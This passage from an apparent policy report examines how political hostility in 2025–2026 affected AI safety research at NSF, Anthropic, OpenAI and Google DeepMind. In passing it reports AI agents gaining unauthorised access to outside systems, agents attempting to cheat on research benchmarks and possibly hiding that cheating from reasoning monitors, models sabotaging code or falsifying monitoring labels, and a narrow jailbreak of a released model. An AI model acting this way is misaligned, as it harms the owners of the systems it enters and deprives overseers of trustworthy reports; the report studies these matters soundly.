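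The examples in the press support the lower figure, since none of the projects described here tested dangerous capabilities or tried to keep a model under control. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) describes nearly two dozen projects on disinformation in the first wave of cancellations, as well as work on detecting deepfakes. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press mentions a study of how AI could reduce bias in medical information. The Spokesman-Review reports that a researcher named Fiesler lost a grant for teaching the public about AI and suspected that the word "misinformation" in its abstract was to blame. Another researcher lost a grant for an AI curriculum three days after Trump signed an order promoting AI education, according to The Hechinger Report.

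Safety research was more at risk when the government punished whole universities. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that nearly 200 of the cancelled grants were part of a general termination of awards to Harvard. Harvard's project on the safety of generative AI was probably among them, because the government was not selecting by topic. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, on a wide range of subjects. Grant Witness (2026) interprets the suspensions as an attack on a university whose staff had defeated earlier cancellations in court. Harvard and Berkeley took part in three of the 11 projects in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A search for hostility to AI safety would miss such losses, because they resulted from the government's disputes with the universities.

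### What courts and Congress restored

On 23 June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants held by University of California researchers. By the end of the month NSF was restoring 114 awards at 45 institutions, because some of the projects had partners elsewhere. The awards kept their original end dates, so researchers who had lost two months had to request an extension. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) reported in October that Grant Witness listed 417 NSF grants as "possibly reinstated" through court orders, settlements or successful appeals.

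In March 2026 a judge in Washington allowed a lawsuit over about 1,600 grants to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). Scott (2026) calculated in *NSF grant data update* that the grants still cancelled in June had $762 million unspent. Subtracting that sum from the $1.4 billion would not show how much the courts restored, because the $762 million leaves out money that researchers had spent before the cancellation. Two of the 18 grants suspended at Berkeley had already been cancelled once and reinstated by court order. A team in that position will find it hard to promise a doctoral student four years of funding, even if the grant survives.

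Congress rejected most of the cuts Trump proposed. He asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, less than half of its usual $9 billion. Congress gave it $8.75 billion in a January 2026 law, according to a post on NSF by Granted AI. Even Trump's request kept funding for AI research "at current levels" while cutting other fields, according to NPR's reporting in *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*, on WBHM. The protection covered AI in general, so NSF could have met it by funding work on more powerful systems and none on their safety.

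### The fall in new grants

Money from Congress reached researchers more slowly than usual. NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to AAU, an association of research universities. That was 24% below the average of about 11,380 over the previous four years. Partway through fiscal 2026, the agency had made 2,179 awards, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in fiscal 2021 to 2024.

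The shortfall in fiscal 2025 was about 2,730 awards, more than all the grants NSF cancelled that spring. It attracts less notice because professors can name a cancelled grant, sue over it and enter it in a database, but have nothing to list when an application goes unanswered. Academic safety research could have lost more from the shortfall than from cancellations, but only if NSF's AI grants fell along with the rest. The published totals do not separate AI from other subjects, let alone safety from other AI research.

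The shortfall will affect the number of published papers only after a delay, because projects under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could last three or four years and other NSF grants run for similar periods. The growth in safety papers at the 2026 conferences is therefore not evidence that the grants were unimportant.

### Effects on papers, students and choice of topic

The most relevant study of output, *Science under Threat?* (2026), compares American and British economics research before and after the US government began screening grants for politically sensitive terms. American output fell relative to British after 2025, and fell further for papers on sensitive subjects, but both estimates are imprecise. The decline was not concentrated among researchers who depended most on federal money. Papers that acknowledged no federal funding also changed, which the study interprets as a sign of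 self-censorship.

This complicates any comparison of AI safety papers with and without federal grants. If researchers without grants also avoid a subject, perhaps because they hope to apply later, the number of papers falls in both groups and the comparison shows no effect. The British comparison avoids that problem, but it would be harder to use for AI safety because the British government was expanding its own support at the time.

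Software engineering is closer to AI. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that NSF rescinded two grants for GenderMag, a project on bias in software, a few weeks after approving the project's latest report. Some researchers in the field changed direction to keep paying their students and publishing. The paper also reports that Google Scholar's count of publications fell about 10%, from 36,700 in 2024 to 33,000 in 2025. But Google Scholar gives only rounded estimates, and few projects cancelled in April 2025 would otherwise have been published that year.

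A shortage of grants is likely to affect students before it reduces the number of published papers. The physics study *Existential dread* (2026) describes mainly negative effects on students, postdoctoral researchers and associate professors, who worried about funding, job security, their mental health and the position of foreign colleagues. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) projects that some doctoral programmes could become too small to teach well, because they depend on outside money to support their students. It also notes that more than half of the people who earned American doctorates in engineering, computer science and mathematics in 2023 held temporary visas. Immigration policy could therefore shrink a university's AI safety group even if its grants did not change.

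No survey seems to have asked AI safety academics whether they have avoided topics, reworded applications or considered leaving the United States. Kempner's survey of scientists on the 2003 grant lists would be easy to adapt, and adding a comparison group of AI researchers who work on other subjects would fix its main weakness.

### Changed wording in grants and calls

Scientists in other fields did reword their work. A study published in The BMJ found that diversity language in newly awarded NIH grants fell by 25% between January 2024 and June 2025, according to BMJ Group. Scientists may have edited their abstracts, or NIH may have chosen different projects. To separate these causes, the researchers compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants. Diversity terms disappeared at ten times the rate of other words, so at least part of the fall came from rewording. Government Executive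 (2026) reported that "climate change" also became rarer in NSF proposals, and that some scientists changed their wording to continue the same research.

TRAILS changed its public language but apparently not its contract. When the institute launched in 2023, NIST said it would support "communities whose voices have been marginalized". By July 2025, the institute was promising research that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" and served "human flourishing" (TRAILS, 2025). The phrase "human flourishing" also appears in the agreement NIST sent to its AI consortium that March. In November, the official abstract of the award still described work with "marginalized and minoritized groups", according to HigherGov's copy.

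Changes in the government's own funding calls affect AI safety more directly. The table compares Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with AI Forge. The descriptions of AI Forge come from NSF's *AI Forge*, the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* and DARPA's (2026) report on the programme's research challenges.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
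| Stated aim | Systems whose safety is assured "with high levels of confidence" | Reliable, predictable and secure AI for national security |
| Inner workings | Reverse-engineering and interpreting models | Interpretability that operators can act on |
| Unwanted behaviour | Monitoring, and systems that pursue unintended objectives | Control, including of "future, more capable AI systems" |
| Attackers | Excluded | Adversarial robustness |
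| Influence on the topics | NSF with two philanthropic partners | DARPA, NSF and CAISI, after a workshop with eight leading AI companies |

AI Forge still covers AI safety, despite the new wording. University groups that want to interpret models or keep them under human control fit it at least as well as they fitted the older call, and groups that study jailbreaks fit it better. Specialists in safe robots who have no interest in military or intelligence uses may find it harder to apply. Whether the research itself continued depends on which projects AI Forge funds, and it had not funded any by late August.

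### Money from philanthropy, Britain and companies

Philanthropy was part of the federal effort before the political turn, so its presence now does not by itself show that it is replacing federal money. Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million to NSF, which ran the competition under rules that barred the donor's employees from taking part in any proposal. A foundation that pays universities directly decides which topics matter. That may suit AI safety, which Open Philanthropy has long considered important, but it makes the field more dependent on the one philanthropic funder often acknowledged in safety papers.

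By early 2026, UK AISI had granted more than £15 million (about $20 million) to outside researchers, as much as the entire budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. There is no published figure for how much went to American universities. The institute opened its Challenge Fund a month before NSF's mass cancellations, so the fund was not set up to rescue American projects. American professors who replace federal grants with UK money still depend on a government for funding.

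Companies have more money than either, but their support could compromise researchers' independence. The eight companies at DARPA's workshop could tell academics which weaknesses matter in the newest models, something few professors can find out for themselves. But they also had a reason to steer the programme away from questions that might embarrass them. The Federation of American Scientists argued for public money because companies may neglect some useful research on trustworthy AI that academics could pursue.

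There is no evidence that any of these sources took over particular cancelled projects. Establishing displacement would require following named researchers from a lost NSF grant to a new funder and comparing the proposals they submitted to each.

### Records that could settle the question

Most of the data needed is already public. NSF posts the abstract of every award, and since its June 2026 update, Grant Witness has recorded each affected grant's cancellations and reinstatements. A researcher could combine the two datasets, take all the computing directorate's AI grants from fiscal 2018 to 2026, and sort them by topic, as the Federation of American Scientists did. Applying the growth formula for exposed and comparison fields would then show whether safety grants fell more than other AI grants.

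The original sample of 100 abstracts a year would be too small. A topic with 6% of the money might account for six grants, or fewer after removing abstracts that are not about AI. Chance alone could turn six into three, which would look as if the field had shrunk by half. Language models can now classify all roughly 1,000 abstracts a year, and a person could check a portion of them. Silva used language models this way on conference papers.

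Award numbers in papers' acknowledgements would link the grants to later publications, but the combined dataset would still omit projects that never received a grant. NSF keeps the applications it rejected or returned without review, and could publish how many there were on each topic without naming any applicant. If safety applications held steady while awards fell, the agency's decisions would probably be the cause. If applications fell first, researchers had probably turned to other subjects or funders.

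## Anthropic during its dispute with the US administration

In the first half of 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic and then restricted its newest models, but the company still published as much alignment research as in the first half of 2025. The most direct interference came in June 2026, when an export order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from those models for at least two weeks. Anthropic had also weakened its commitments by dropping its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but there is no sign so far that this reduced its research.

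### From an accusation to a blacklist

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on social media that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. Sacks argued that Anthropic's warnings had prompted a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California law the company had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks's charge affects research as well as lobbying, because anyone who accepts it will read a report on a dangerous model as an attempt to promote regulation.

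Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. The military wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The company cited doubts about its models' reliability and the danger to people's rights, according to a paraphrase of its announcement in Plushcap's *February 2026 Summaries* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued on CNBC in November that many of the department's suppliers develop weapons and cannot rely on software whose terms forbid weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview).

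At the end of February 2026, after the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He signed the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. The decision barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI, reportedly in part because he had worked at Anthropic.

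Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

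The appeals court held that the law requires only a reasonable fear of harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It did not find that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The judges also gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Almost any AI developer has that ability. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

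Part of the evidence against Anthropic came from refusals, a kind of safeguard that safety researchers develop. Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, raised a related objection in a court brief. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get the company blacklisted. This is a prediction about the whole industry, made in support of one side in a lawsuit.

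### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse, including hacking. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones in time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

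According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, reported a jailbreak that it said gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which works for a few requests, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic believed that no developer could rule out narrow ones. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore stop nearly every release in the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able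 to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

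The order is weaker evidence of hostility to Anthropic than the blacklisting is. The White House also asked OpenAI, which was not in a legal battle with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. In March the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much, which gave the company a reason to loosen its safeguards for military customers. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department acted because it thought Fable's restrictions were too easy to break, which gave Anthropic a reason to do more research on resisting jailbreaks.

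The ban on foreign employees was the most serious part for safety researchers. Scientists without an American passport could no longer run experiments on the company's most capable models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. Read literally, the ban also covered outside testers such as the staff of UK AISI, who had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic has not said how many projects stopped. Older models remained available, and two or three weeks is a short delay for a project that takes months.

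### Alignment posts by quarter

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists part of the company's output, with dates. The table is based on the blog as it stood on 9 August 2026. It counts each research entry once, whether it is a full paper, a short note, a tool or a risk report, and excludes three notices about a new team and a fellowship programme.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
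|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 2026 | 9 | 8 | 2 (July only) | – |

The table excludes system cards, because a company that releases more models publishes more cards even if its research stays the same. It also excludes some items on Anthropic's general research page, *Research*, where the latest items in July 2026 included a drone experiment and a study of how Canadians use Claude.

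The first halves of 2025 and 2026 have 17 entries each. The team published 13 in the four months after Hegseth's decision, March to June 2026, compared with 11 in the same months of 2025. The monthly figure fell from five in March to one in June, the month of the export order, but it is too erratic to interpret with much confidence, since the team had published nothing in May or September 2025. Most of the work that appeared in June must have been done before the order, so any loss from the lockout would show up later in the year.

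Output that stays level can still fall relative to a comparison field, as it did for gun research. The number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML grew about 2.3-fold between 2025 and 2026. If those papers are the comparison field, the growth formula gives level output a value of 1/2.3, or about 0.43, an apparent loss of more than half.

That figure does not measure the effect of the dispute. The conference papers predate the blacklisting, and many came from newcomers to the subject. The blog's output had also levelled off well before Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon, with 17 entries in the first half of 2025, 18 in the second half and 17 in the first half of 2026. The sharp rise before that was probably due in part to the team posting many short notes after the autumn of 2024, whereas most earlier entries are substantial papers.

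The research topics did not become more cautious either. In July 2026, weeks after the export controls ended, the team published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified the labels used to monitor AI systems. A company trying to escape the charge of fear-mongering would have had good reason to withhold them. The team's tools from the same period include AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that other researchers can use to test their detection methods.

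Other teams kept publishing too. The interpretability group issued its usual research notes, *Circuits Updates*, in June 2026. By November the company had released an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission, and a report on other unintended actions, both listed on its alignment team's page. Accidents prompted some of this work, so more reports do not necessarily mean that the company had increased its research effort.

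There is little sign that Anthropic relabelled its safety research. The Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, was already describing its subject as national security in 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon. In November 2026 Anthropic still described the team's purpose as coordination on "AI safety", though the team's latest projects were mostly defensive, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software.

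### A study of automated researchers and a system card

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents can do a kind of alignment research. They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result and then trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt.

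The score for each benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. This keeps an agent from neglecting one test to excel at the others. The evaluators also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

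For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The conditions were unequal because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

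A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%, according to Anthropic's summary. The researchers relied on the agents' written reasoning to catch these attempts and warned that future models might not reveal cheating in their reasoning. In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Nobody tested whether such gains survive long further training on other tasks, and the method cannot address failures that have no benchmark.

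The study makes research output harder to infer from staff numbers. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in model use, while the researchers paid human participants $150 an hour. A company could lose scientists in a political dispute and still produce more experiments than before, at least on problems that a benchmark can measure. Losing people would probably matter more for harder problems, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

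Anthropic published an assessment of its own products, the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 9 June. In it, the company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In a statement three days later, Anthropic said that the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

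The admission about Mythos 5 went against Anthropic's commercial interest, and a company that wanted to avoid official attention might have worded it more gently. The judgement about the weapons threshold is harder to rely on, because Anthropic both set the threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it.

### The dropped pledge to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's set of rules for handling the risks of increasingly capable models. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety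 work, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of the company's models.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful ones would then set the pace. It also observed that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules. It was no longer willing to accept limits without a law that also applied to its rivals. On this account, politics contributed to the retreat through the lack of such a law rather than through attacks on the company.

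Critics think Anthropic was glad to drop an expensive promise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the prospectus the company filed in October, before selling shares to the public, played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow its progress, but the only one of his proposals that Anthropic promised in the prospectus to adopt without similar action by rivals was placing outside evaluators inside the company. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves itself, and the company told investors it would lose to competitors without such AI. Both readings fit the change in policy, since a company that fears being overtaken has both commercial and safety reasons to reject pausing alone.

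Anthropic seems unlikely to have dropped the pledge as a concession to the Pentagon, which was complaining about limits on military use, not about pauses in development. Anthropic kept those limits and went to court over them. The policy did take effect while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give way, only days before Hegseth announced the blacklisting.

A weaker promise could still lead to less research. Under the old policy, a team that failed to develop adequate safeguards could in principle delay a valuable product, so executives had a strong reason to fund the team. Without the threat of a pause, the team has to compete for money and computing power on other grounds. Counting the new Risk Reports as research could hide a decline, and even make a company that had loosened its rules appear more productive, because the policy requires the reports whether or not anyone has done new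 experiments.

The figures so far show no decline, since the 13 blog entries between March and June 2026 all appeared under version 3.0. Most of those projects probably began under the old policy, so 2027 would be a better test. Anthropic has also paused some work even without the pledge to do so. After its models broke into outside systems, it stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited such pauses in November when they called for stricter rules. A voluntary pause is weaker than a promised one, because the company can end it at any time. Anthropic's pause also temporarily reduced the number of tests, for safety rather than political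 reasons.

### Whether hostility could raise output

The dispute did not leave Anthropic short of money. It had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and about $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Thezvi attributes its first-half net loss of $80.7 billion largely to an accounting rule, which required the company to record a higher value for notes that investors could convert into shares as its own value rose. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock exchange, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that estimate. A university group that lost its only federal grant would have had no comparable source of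 money.

The administration's hostility could even have increased Anthropic's safety research. Scientists who care about safety may prefer an employer that refused the Pentagon, and customers may trust it more. Published experiments support the company's reputation for safety, so it has a reason to produce more of them while officials attack it. Lutnick also lifted the export controls on terms that commit Anthropic to finding and fixing security risks. By December, the administration, which had blacklisted Anthropic, was meeting with it and the other signatories of the White House accord to agree on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year.

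There is little evidence for any of these effects. Anthropic has not published how many safety researchers it gained or lost during the dispute, and its revenue may have grown because Claude is good at programming. The stock market listing could also have the opposite effect. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus names the Pentagon among the risks to the business. Shareholders who worry about that risk may press the company to settle.

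Anthropic's case alone cannot show whether political headwinds reduce safety research, because nobody can observe what the company would have published without the dispute. In 2026 it also released stronger models, began to automate part of its research, loosened its safety policy and had to investigate its own accidents. Any of these could have raised or lowered the number of publications. A monthly record of the share of staff and computing power devoted to safety would help to separate their effects from those of the dispute.

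Anthropic is also an unrepresentative case. Officials attacked it because it had spoken out for regulation and refused to drop its restrictions, so it was probably among the companies least likely to abandon safety research under pressure. A less committed developer might give way sooner. The attack may also have been a warning to others, since the judge in California found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker. If a rival dropped a safeguard or shelved an awkward study to avoid the same treatment, the loss would not appear in Anthropic's output.

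## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: politics against commercial pressure

Before Donald Trump returned to office, OpenAI dissolved its main long-term safety team in May 2024, and Google DeepMind was publishing fewer papers on generative AI that year. Competition also seems to explain the later cutbacks at both companies better than politics does, judging by what employees told reporters and by similar cuts to research that no politician had attacked. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and tested its own defences more heavily. Political hostility to AI safety may still have made some cutbacks easier, and at least one safety researcher left Google over its contract with the Pentagon.

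### What companies published before 2025

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the published research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic work, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and omits work that companies publish only on their own websites, so the researchers added research papers and posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

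To find work on safety and reliability, they then removed the papers that contained none of the words on a list that included "safety", "evaluation", "privacy" and "trust", which was about half. They used an OpenAI language model to filter out roughly two-thirds of the rest and sort the remaining 1,178 into eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. Their definition is much broader than the one Silva used in the conference counts, since it includes bias, privacy and everyday reliability. Strauss and colleagues do not report how often the model's classifications matched a person's.

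Each institution received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. On this count the companies produced 1,527 papers, about one in six of them on safety and reliability, and the universities produced 3,578, about one in eight. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the company papers, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. OpenAI averaged about a dozen papers a year, too few to reveal a trend.

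Company research on alignment and testing accelerated, while ethics and bias became mainly academic subjects. Only about 4% of company papers dealt with risks and uses such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts catastrophic risks first, but they infer these motives from the papers' topics, not from interviews or internal documents. Their alignment category includes making models helpful as well as harmless, so companies had commercial reasons to expand this research whatever they thought about catastrophic risks.

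Lawsuits give companies another reason to avoid some topics. If a developer's own scientists find that its chatbot makes users dependent, anyone who sues can use that finding as evidence. The sample contains only six company papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none covers addiction or users' attachment to chatbots.

Only three of the study's 63 months fall after 2024, so it reveals almost nothing about Trump's second term. It is useful here as a baseline because companies had turned away from research on bias before his administration attacked the subject. Anyone who compared 2023 with 2026 could easily blame the administration for a decline that had begun earlier.

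Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers, on safety and other topics, fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google was withholding research from competitors and that DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product. The data may exaggerate the fall, because OpenAlex may not yet have recorded all of 2024's papers. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, although the three main machine learning conferences accepted about a third more papers in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues also collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from DeepMind's. But DeepMind's decline was steeper than the universities', so missing records probably do not explain all of it.

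### OpenAI's safety teams

In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

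Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. Five people familiar with the team supported Leike's account and said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The reported causes were therefore a shortage of computing power and a struggle for control of the company. Joe Biden was president when Leike resigned, and the government had announced an AI safety institute only six months earlier, so official support for the field was close to its peak.

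Later that month Altman announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2024). It was to make recommendations on important decisions, which is no substitute for running experiments. By August eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). At least three of them (Schulman, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner) later worked at Anthropic, so some of the research OpenAI lost probably continued at a competitor.

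OpenAI closed another group in early 2026, though this may have reduced research only slightly. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the group's seven employees to other teams. OpenAI had created the group in 2024 to promote its mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description that gave it the broader job of keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). That change came with a commercial reorganisation, whereas governments dropped "safety" for political reasons.

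OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The newspaper reported that OpenAI did so at the end of July 2026. On 18 August, a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that different senior researchers are now responsible for biological risks and for hacking.

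OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining. It was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and drop "side quests". Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left earlier in July, according to Fortune (2026), but nobody appears to have lost a job in the reorganisation itself. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, stayed to study AI systems that improve themselves. Dividing the work puts evaluators closer to the engineers who can fix a model, but leaves no single team that can see how several dangers might combine. Nothing published so far shows whether OpenAI ran fewer tests afterwards.

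### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days to examine a newer model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the work told the Financial Times that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

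OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and Heidecke said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Software can run in a day a benchmark that once took people weeks, so the length of the testing period is a poor measure of how many tests OpenAI ran. Testers can also estimate what a determined attacker could get from a model by training it further on specialised material, such as biology texts, and seeing what else it can do. But the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The company said that no common standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

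Another complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during development, and then kept changing the model before release. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the shortened tests, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing catastrophic risks.

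By 9 April 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its test results in a model card, a document much like a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had evaluated the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an August letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. If Google's account is accurate, the delay kept findings from the public for a time but did not reduce testing.

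### Publication limits and a transferred team at Google DeepMind

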